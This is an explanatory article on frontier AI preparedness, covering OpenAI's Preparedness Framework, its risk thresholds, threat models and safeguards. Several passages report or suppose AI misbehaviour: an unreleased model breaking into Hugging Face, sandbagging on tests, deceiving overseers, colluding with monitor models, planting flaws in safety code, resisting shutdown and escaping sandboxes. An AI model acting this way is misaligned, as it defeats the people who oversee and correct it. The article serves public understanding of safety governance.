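# Preparedness in frontier AI safety: anticipating serious harms before a model is released

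## What does preparedness mean in frontier AI safety?

Preparedness is the part of AI safety in which developers try to foresee severe harms from their most capable models and prepare safeguards before they are needed. OpenAI gave the work this name in 2023, and other developers do much the same under names such as "responsible scaling" or "frontier safety". Developers work ahead because some defences, such as protecting a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service, take a long time to build, and because a single training run can give a new model a dangerous skill that its predecessor lacked.

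A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its generality makes harm hard to prevent, because the same skills can serve useful and dangerous purposes. A model that finds security flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a hospital's, and one that explains a failed laboratory procedure to a vaccine researcher can explain it to somebody making a weapon. A developer therefore can't avoid the danger by declining to build a weapons product.

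Preparedness deals with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm from a chatbot giving bad legal advice or helping one person run a scam is far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles such cases through its other safety work.

### The basic terms

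A model can contribute to severe harm in two ways. In misuse, a person uses the model for a harmful purpose. In misaligned behaviour, the model takes a harmful or unauthorised action that neither its developer nor its user intended. A defence against one may not work against the other. For example, closing a would-be terrorist's account stops them from using the model through it, but has no effect on a misaligned model running inside the developer's network.

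A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular actor or model could cause a particular harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI splits the path into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Developers can use this account to identify where an attacker without AI would get stuck. If most amateurs fail at growing the pathogen, a model that can help troubleshoot laboratory work is more dangerous than one that only repeats textbook information, so testers know to check for that ability.

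This testing uses capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do in a dangerous area rather than what it usually does. A model may refuse every question about nerve agents and still be able to answer them, and an attacker who steals the model or finds a clever prompt can get those answers. So testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by using better prompts, added tools, extra training or a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding new ways to get more out of an existing model.

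A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stated safeguards in place. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It can cross the threshold even if nobody has attempted an attack. Setting the level in advance matters because a company that set it after seeing the results, with a finished product and rivals close behind, would be tempted to choose a convenient one.

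A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, uses the term "frontier mitigations" for the protections developers apply to the models themselves. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* sorts these into measures that limit what a model can do, train it to behave well, detect and interrupt harmful use, control who gets access, or support defences in the wider world. Securing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, is also a safeguard. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring and train its refusals away.

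### The Preparedness team

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. Its mission was to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks" in four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The announcement was part of OpenAI's contribution to the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit. A few months earlier, OpenAI and other leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments.

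The team's remit covered models from those OpenAI expected to build soon to those with "AGI-level capabilities". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The remit therefore included models that nobody could test because they did not yet exist. OpenAI also asked how dangerous its models would be if people misused them, "both now and in the future", and what an attacker would do with stolen weights.

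Alongside the team, OpenAI launched a public contest to find threats it might have missed, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, tampering with the doses of patients' medicines and disrupting flight paths by radio. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework eighteen months later.

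The announcement also promised a written policy on evaluations, protective actions and oversight. On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which made the team responsible for running evaluations, forecasting changes in risk, watching for unlisted categories of danger and sending a monthly report to the company's leadership and board. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

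### The work in order

Both versions of OpenAI's framework describe roughly the same sequence of work.

1. Choosing risks. The developer decides which severe harms its models could plausibly help to cause, writes a threat model for each and sets thresholds. OpenAI applies five criteria, among them that the harm be measurable and new.
2. Forecasting. The developer estimates when a coming model might cross a threshold. In the Beta, OpenAI gave lead time as the reason for this step: hardening security, for instance, takes long enough that work has to start before the dangerous model exists. It planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger, and to keep an internal "preparedness roadmap".
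3. Testing. The developer runs capability evaluations during training and before release. In version 2, OpenAI divides these into automated tests, which are quick enough to repeat for every model, and slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts.
4. Readying safeguards. The developer builds defences against each path to harm, then checks whether they work. Under version 2, OpenAI starts this work as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.
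5. Deciding. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group drawn from across the company, reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership takes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

A hypothetical developer plans a model called Heron. Its staff have already written a threat model in which a person with some laboratory training makes a known pathogen. In January, tests on smaller models suggest that Heron, due to finish training in July, will give such a person real help. The developer immediately starts training filters to catch dangerous biology questions, hiring reviewers for suspicious accounts and reducing the number of employees who can copy the weights. In May, an unfinished version of Heron passes the warning score the developer had set for its automated tests, so the developer asks outside biologists whether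 the model helps with practical laboratory work as well as with exam questions. It does, and the advisory group concludes that Heron has crossed the threshold. When hired attackers get past the filters within a week, the group asks for a repair and a second round of attacks. The leadership releases Heron to a few vetted laboratories in August and to everyone else in October, after the repaired filters have withstood attack. Without the January forecast, the developer would have finished training Heron before it had built any filters.

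In practice, forecasts can be wrong, and a new prompting technique can suddenly raise a model's measured ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) includes a worked example of this. The team discovers a better way of prompting, recalculates, and finds that a model still in training will reach the top risk level in cybersecurity within six months. The team then asks for a fast-track review, and training of that model stops until mitigations are in place.

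### From four risk levels to two thresholds

In the Beta, OpenAI graded each risk area as low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a low-risk model helped attackers only with tasks such as translation. A medium-risk model made skilled attackers markedly faster, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. A high-risk model could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show that an attack on them would work. A critical-risk model could produce working "zero-day" exploits across all software projects. These exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

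OpenAI would grade every model twice in each area, before and after mitigations. It would release a model only if its grade after mitigation was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. For example, OpenAI could still release a model graded high in cybersecurity before mitigation, provided that refusals, restricted access or some other measure lowered the grade to medium. A grade of high or critical before mitigation would also require the company to tighten security against theft.

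For that second grade, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on the model after mitigation as before. This works well for refusals, because a model that declines to answer scores lower. But vetting customers or monitoring accounts doesn't change the model's answers, so testing the model alone can't measure how much protection those measures add.

Version 2, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025, separates the two matters. OpenAI first judges what the model can do, in a Capabilities Report, and then judges the defences around it, in a Safeguards Report that maps each path to harm to the measures against it. Low and medium disappeared, on the grounds that those levels had played no part in how the company actually ran the work. Two thresholds remain:

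- High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development.
- Critical means that a model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards during development too, whether or not it ever plans a release. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet this standard, it must halt further development.

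The list of risks changed as well. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, and added a separate category for AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "Research Categories", which are dangers it studies but doesn't yet have thresholds for. That list also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the result as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

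Version 2 is stricter than the Beta in cybersecurity but looser in biology. Its Critical threshold in cybersecurity is easier to reach because it refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the Beta's referred to exploits across all software projects. In biology, the Beta counted a model as Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known biological threat, and as High if it helped an expert devise even a weak new threat. Neither case appears in the newer definitions. High now concerns novices and known threats, and Critical concerns experts and highly dangerous new agents, or a model that can carry out the whole process by itself.

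The rule for release also came to depend more on judgement. The earlier threshold, "Medium or below", was at least a grade on a published scale, though OpenAI assigned the grade itself. Under version 2, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group advises on what is sufficient. OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards but warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a website that follows developers' safety practices, objects that OpenAI does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right as a reading of the text, but a fixed scale would not have solved the problem, because no one had a reliable way to grade a whole system of safeguards in 2023 either.

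The improvement is clearer on misaligned behaviour. The Beta's rules covered it in one sentence, which required dependable evidence that a model at the critical level would not start such dangerous tasks unless somebody told it to. In version 2, OpenAI sets out separate safeguards for misaligned models and lists the kinds of claim it might have to support: that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that human and AI overseers would catch it, or that it has no access to the tools it would need. AI Lab Watch welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

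### The version in force

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework. By then an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that another, called Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as signs of growing risk. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, much of whose wording dated from 2023.

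OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite before Astra appeared. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 update as the framework behind that judgement. It had apparently still not published version 3 at the start of December, so version 2 is the current text.

The company's practice has since gone beyond that text. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews at three stages: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and release. It also mentions safety cases, structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

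Later that month OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company would base those thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity tracks a model's general ability, whereas the existing High and Critical thresholds describe particular things a model could do or help a person do, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network.

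### What other developers call it

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed a similar kind of policy, the "responsible scaling policy", before OpenAI published the Beta, which acknowledges such policies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the name. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework and Meta a Frontier AI Framework. In version 2 of its own framework, OpenAI notes that its pair of reports parallels Anthropic's practice and that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria for choosing risks.

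New laws have added more names. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses the term "Frontier AI Framework" for what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls a "Safety & Security Framework". OpenAI addresses both with one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

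The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give the names and terms those companies used in 2025.

| Developer | Document | Word for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Capability threshold (High, Critical) |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Risk tier (1 to 3) |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability threshold, linked to AI Safety Levels |
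| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Level |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Risk threshold (moderate, high, critical) |

These terms have different meanings, even within one company. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it.

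The documents differ more on misaligned behaviour. The Frontier Governance Framework has a category for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and its second tier includes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. The Preparedness Framework has no such threshold. Under version 2, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model is High or Critical in one of three tracked areas, such as cybersecurity. A deceptive model with modest skills in all three would not trigger that requirement. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for misaligned behaviour. That year, Google DeepMind added a discussion of models that might resist their operators' control.

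The texts also differ on internal deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around its overseers. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework applies more widely inside the company, since it covers major AI agents that only staff use. Its requirements at the High level depend on the type of risk. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a model that is High in biology, the framework lists strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release, but no separate condition for use by OpenAI's staff.

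## How does preparing before release differ from responding afterwards?

Developers prepare for harms that a forecast or test result suggests could happen, and respond to harms already observed. OpenAI has recently had to do both.

In 2025 OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT, and The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to the chatbot. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that OpenAI acknowledged its safety features could "degrade" after long conversations. The company changed how ChatGPT answers in sensitive conversations, made crisis hotlines easier to reach and set up an eight-person council to advise it on users' wellbeing.

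In August 2026, OpenAI ran a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model that it later designated Critical in cybersecurity. Based on the results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It published a warning the next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| | Preparing before release | Responding afterwards |
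|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A forecast or test result | An observed harm |
| Evidence | Threat models, capability evaluations, trends across models | Complaints, usage logs, investigations, lawsuits |
| Tools | Refusal training, restricted access, security for weights, delay | Closing accounts, changing or withdrawing the product |
| Typical failure | Guarding against the wrong harm, or missing one nobody imagined | Acting too late |

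Evidence is usually better after release. A company can count complaints, read the conversations behind them and check whether a fix has reduced them. Before release, a preparedness team has to argue from a threat model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* concedes that the company's assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how somebody would make a biological weapon, and that they can't definitively predict real misuse. OpenAI acts on them anyway because the stakes are so high. It is also hard to know whether the safeguards work. When frameworks like OpenAI's were less than a year old, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* pointed out that no empirical studies had tested whether such measures prevent catastrophes.

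Developers can also prepare for a danger that never arrives. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI now describes this approach as "outsized caution" relative to the apparent power of the systems at the time. Such mistakes are hard to spot because, when nothing bad happens, a developer often can't tell whether its safeguard worked or the danger was never there.

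### OpenAI's three safety teams

In December 2023, OpenAI divided its work on AI risk among three teams, roughly by how far off the models were. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness evaluated frontier models, and Superalignment tried to anticipate threats from "superintelligent" systems far more capable than people. Under this division, misuse of ChatGPT belonged to Safety Systems. The Federation of American Scientists argued that developers can and should deal with present and future harms at the same time.

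Aleksander Madry, who led Preparedness, instead sorted the teams by who would cause the harm in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk he gave that month (Madry, 2023). Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment worried about bad AIs harming people. He placed Preparedness between them, to work out what bad people could do with AI as it improved. This division does not quite fit the framework his team published nine days later, which also covered models that could copy themselves out of the company or do AI research without help.

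The arrangement did not last. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter later said that other teams were doing some of its research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had placed Preparedness inside Safety Systems. In another job listing, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI says the team's work includes predicting models' "misalignment propensities", so the team's remit had come to include harm from misaligned models as well as from people who misuse them.

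### Harms that leave no time to respond

If something goes wrong, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, retrain the model or switch it off. None of these steps affects copies of the weights that a thief has taken or that the developer has published, and nobody can recall those copies. OpenAI therefore thinks that a developer should ask, before releasing weights, how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by training it further. Dangerous knowledge can't be recalled either, though the problem is on a smaller scale. A person who has received a working recipe for a poison still has it after losing the account.

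In his talk, Madry imagined a company discovering one day that its model is "doing some very bad stuff". By then the harm may already be under way. He added that if a model has gained abilities its developer hasn't noticed, more people will want to steal it, while the developer's security will still be suited to the weaker model it thought it had.

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, one condition for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible remedy can stop it once it has begun. A contagious pathogen that takes months to kill most of its victims can still qualify if it has spread too far to contain by the time anyone identifies it. OpenAI also counts AI self-improvement as a potentially irremediable risk. In the earlier Beta version, it warned that a sudden burst of improvement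 "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

Suppose that criminals use a chatbot to run a fraud that costs its victims $1 million a day, and the developer stops it after 30 days. The victims lose $30 million, and a response twice as fast would have saved half of that. Now suppose that another misuse of the model could cause a single event that does $100 billion of damage within a few hours. A faster response would save nothing, because the damage would be over before anyone could act. If the event has a 1% chance of happening, its expected cost (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion, about 33 times the loss from the fraud. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth up to $500 million.

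The weak point in this argument is the 1% estimate. Investigators can count the fraud's victims and add up their losses afterwards, but nobody can directly measure the probability of an event that has never happened. The catastrophe has the larger expected cost only if its probability is above 0.03%. Someone who estimated the probability at 0.01% would calculate an expected cost of $10 million, and could reasonably spend the money on fighting fraud instead.

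If a developer released fifty models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, it would have about a 60% chance of seeing no disasters at all. A clean record is therefore a poor guide to rare disasters, even though experience is an excellent guide to fraud. OpenAI accepts a similar point in a footnote to version 2, where it says that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but new ones may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

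### Learning from release

OpenAI nevertheless relies heavily on experience. It practises iterative deployment, releasing a series of increasingly powerful models and learning from how people use each one. Mądry defended this practice in a written statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*. He argued that careful, gradual releases let OpenAI learn from "observed risk and misuse" and build defences accordingly, and give society time to understand the technology and prepare for it. He also promised that OpenAI would be proactive, developing protections for the systems it would build in the longer term as well as for current ones. He did not discuss whether this promise could conflict with learning from releases.

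In a talk three days later, Madry made a stronger argument for release. He said that a team, however clever, will never identify some dangers "when just sitting in the room and thinking deeply". These dangers appear only when a great many people start using a model in ways nobody planned. The weakening of ChatGPT's safety features in long conversations is plausibly an example, since a test made up of single questions would miss it.

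OpenAI later linked its case to a view of how AI progresses. The company used to expect a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If that were right, developers could only practise for the leap and treat weak models with more care than they seemed to need. It now expects a series of steps, in which developers learn from each model about the next one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

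Learning from a released model is compatible with preparing first only if the next model is similar enough for the lessons to carry over and people can recover from the worst thing the current model can do.

For years OpenAI had good reason to think that its models met the condition about recovery, because they were too weak to cause irrecoverable harm. In April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon. Once models are that capable, releasing one to find out whether it can help start a pandemic puts the public at risk. The condition about resemblance is also uncertain, and OpenAI itself cautions that insights from earlier models are useful "but not definitive" for later systems and new ways of training.

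OpenAI accepts that some models may be too risky for an ordinary release. It might then test a model in a secure setting, open it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has made but not the model itself. These precautions are sensible but reduce what the company learns, because a few vetted laboratories will turn up fewer surprises than millions of strangers would. So preparing before release and learning from problems afterwards conflict for the most dangerous models. Preparation should take priority there, since the harm from a release could outweigh what the company learns from it.

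In its Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI wrote that decisions about when it is safe to proceed must be proactive and based on science. A footnote defines "proactive" as aiming to develop the science "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary". Aviation authorities can learn from a crash and make the next flight safer. Under OpenAI's definition, when the first model that poses a catastrophic danger appears, its developer should already know how to measure the danger and how to judge whether the defences against it are adequate.

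The definition states an aim but sets no deadline. It also allows frequent releases, provided the company's understanding stays ahead of its models. The Beta opens by crediting iterative deployment with helping OpenAI improve its safety systems proactively (OpenAI, 2023).

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI also describes a looser standard, under which the best time to act is when harmful effects "begin to surface" but before risks "fully materialize". Waiting for early effects would work for fraud, which usually starts small, but a sudden attack may give no such warning. In the same passage, OpenAI also promises early work on risks that are still far from deployment, which is closer to the Beta's definition.

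### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Evidence from current products informs forecasts about future ones. In its Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI planned to use the misuse it observed to update its evaluations and to notice dangers it was not yet tracking. Its sample scorecard for persuasion, which used placeholder figures, included experiments testing whether a model could change people's political beliefs. It also included data from real use, listing the share of users who were using the model for political persuasion and whether any electoral campaign relied on it.

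Monitoring after release can be part of the plan. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "usage monitoring" as one safeguard for a model that sometimes helps with harmful requests. The company would have to show that automated systems and human reviewers can stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The time available depends on the threat. Reviewers may have weeks to notice someone making a pathogen, who has to obtain materials and grow it before releasing it, but they might have only minutes to stop an automated cyberattack. The developer has to estimate this time and build a fast enough system before releasing the model. If evidence later suggests that a safeguard isn't working, OpenAI commits to checking that evidence and reviewing whether its protections are still sufficient.

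Companies can also rehearse their response to an emergency. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) put the company's Safety Advisory Group in charge of calling safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff would build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. The drills were meant to set default responses to foreseeable scenarios and to test how well those responses would withstand pressures from the company's business and culture. A drill might start with a mock report that somebody has copied a model's weights overnight. Staff would then have to establish who can cut off access, who calls the authorities, and whether anyone is willing to take a profitable product offline during the working day.

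OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both preparation and response. Besides risk tiers, it has sections on detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that such response plans can matter before release too.

### Mental health and the head of preparedness

On 27 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company was hiring a head of preparedness for $555,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI had moved Madry, who had led its preparedness work, to another role in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), one of the two executives who took over his duties had since moved to another job at OpenAI and the other had left the company.

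Altman's post covered the expected subjects of cybersecurity, biology and systems that can improve themselves. It also covered models' effect on mental health, which he said "we saw a preview of in 2025", as Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* reports. OpenAI's narrower formal listing, *Head of Preparedness*, tied the job to "new risks of severe harm" and gave cyber and biology as examples of major risk areas, but did not mention mental health.

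The number of people involved is a reason to include mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week were discussing severe mental distress with ChatGPT, though SiliconANGLE notes that the data did not suggest ChatGPT necessarily caused it. If a future model gravely harmed one in 500 of a million such people, the 2,000 victims would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Altman's word "preview" also implies that the 2025 cases were an early sample of something larger, so he was basing a forecast on harm already observed.

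However, the harm builds up one user at a time, and the developer can change the product while it does. A suicide is irreversible, but for the company the problem as a whole is closer to the 30-day fraud than to the $100 billion event. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI left both persuasion and the study of models' effects on emotional wellbeing to its other safety work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected to the removal of persuasion, arguing that developers need to track risks "long before they become problems". The objection applies to some extent to mental health too, since OpenAI was already studying the subject in April 2025 and was still answering lawsuits about it later that year.

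Some of the protections OpenAI then worked on would operate before any harm occurs. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025), the company said it was building a system to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and automatically move those it identifies as minors to a more protected version.

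## How do developers decide which harms to prepare for?

OpenAI writes a threat model for each danger and checks the danger against five criteria. A danger that meets all five becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI then sets thresholds for it, measures major new models against them and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses one. OpenAI puts some of the dangers that don't meet all five criteria on a second list for research. It removes others from the framework, as it did with persuasion in 2025.

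### From threat model to threshold

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI gets from an imagined attacker to a required safeguard in four steps.

1. Actor. At the High level, the attacker is a novice who doesn't work for a government and wants to carry out a terrorist attack.
2. Obstacle. The novice lacks expert knowledge and has nobody to ask when laboratory work goes wrong.
3. Threshold. A model is High if it gives this person meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021, so repeating what a search engine could find that year doesn't count.
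4. Safeguard. OpenAI must protect the model's weights against theft and, before release, have strong defences against misuse.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model.

At OpenAI's High level, the danger comes from the number of people who could mount an attack. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a pathogen if they knew how. A group of 30,000 experts would probably include no such person, but a group of 30 million people with some scientific training would include about 30. OpenAI accordingly describes the risk at this level as more likely and more frequent attacks with known agents.

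At the Critical level, a model can either help an expert create a new weapon or do the whole job without human help. OpenAI's standard for such a weapon is a new biological agent comparable to those in "Class A", a US government grouping of agents that kill a large share of their victims and spread easily. Such an agent could kill millions of people, and society would have few defences against it. Some safeguards that stop novices would be weaker against experts. For example, if a developer gives access only to people with a relevant laboratory job, a malicious expert may well qualify. OpenAI says it would halt development and also contribute to pandemic preparedness, which would help no matter which company's model the attacker had used.

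The word "meaningful" leaves a lot to judgement. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% would double the risk from that person, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that would count as meaningful. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemistry, because biological threats can be more severe. This saves effort, but the tests might miss a model that is unusually capable in chemistry.

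### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes through which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools such as those of 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor.
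- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or no feasible remedy exists.

A novice's attack with a known pathogen meets all five criteria. It is plausible because a model could supply the expert help that the novice lacks, and OpenAI can measure that help by asking models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. An outbreak could kill thousands of people and spread beyond anyone's control. "Net new" is the least obvious criterion, since experts could make the same pathogen before frontier AI existed, but the attack meets it because a novice could not.

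OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons only on its research list, although a terrorist nuclear attack would be at least as severe as a biological one. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but much of the expertise needed to make a weapon work is classified. OpenAI therefore can't fully study the threat outside a classified setting, so it doesn't meet the criterion of being measurable. The threat is also less plausible than the biological one, because a model can't supply fissile material or specialised equipment. OpenAI still builds in safeguards against high-risk questions about making nuclear weapons and tests how well its models refuse them.

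Nuclear weapons illustrate a drawback of requiring that a danger be measurable. A danger that might kill many people can be left off the main list because a company's testers can't get the information they need to measure it. For nuclear weapons the drawback is fairly small, since governments already guard the materials and the knowledge. It would be larger for a danger that no government was guarding against.

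### The High and Critical thresholds

Three categories currently meet the criteria. The table paraphrases the thresholds that OpenAI set for them in April 2025.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
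| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | With tools, finds and develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal |
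| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries that automation could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by greatly increasing the number of attacks of existing kinds. It also worries that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the monitoring and the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that OpenAI uses to constrain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the other risks on its list.

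AI self-improvement differs from the other harms in the group because faster research does not itself kill anyone. OpenAI tracks it because new dangers could emerge faster than its staff can respond. At the High level, OpenAI requires only strong security, but it holds that by then it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed at the Critical level.

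Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that if the baseline were 2021 instead of 2024, OpenAI would already have been very close to High when it published the threshold. He also points out that one of the two tests for Critical would come too late. It requires a generation of progress, which OpenAI illustrates with the step from its o1 model to o3, to take just four weeks. At that pace, three generations would pass in twelve weeks, before OpenAI could confirm that the acceleration had lasted. The other test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, should give an earlier signal, and OpenAI labels it a "leading indicator".

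### The Research Categories

OpenAI puts a danger on its second list either because the danger needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked dangers. The list has five entries, each with a potential response.

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing them. The response is the misalignment report that OpenAI requires for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category.
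- Sandbagging makes test results unreliable, so OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI's response would be to make this a Tracked Category.
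- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the AI models that monitor it and planting flaws in safety code. For a model that is High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI's argument that its safeguards work would have to hold up despite this behaviour.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons call for stronger safeguards, which OpenAI would choose in consultation with the US government.

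To move onto the main list, a danger has to meet the five criteria. In practice, researchers must turn a vague worry into a specific threat model and then build a test for it. OpenAI has promised to do this work with outside experts and to publish summaries where it can. It reviews the research periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change. There is no deadline, and no test score triggers a move.

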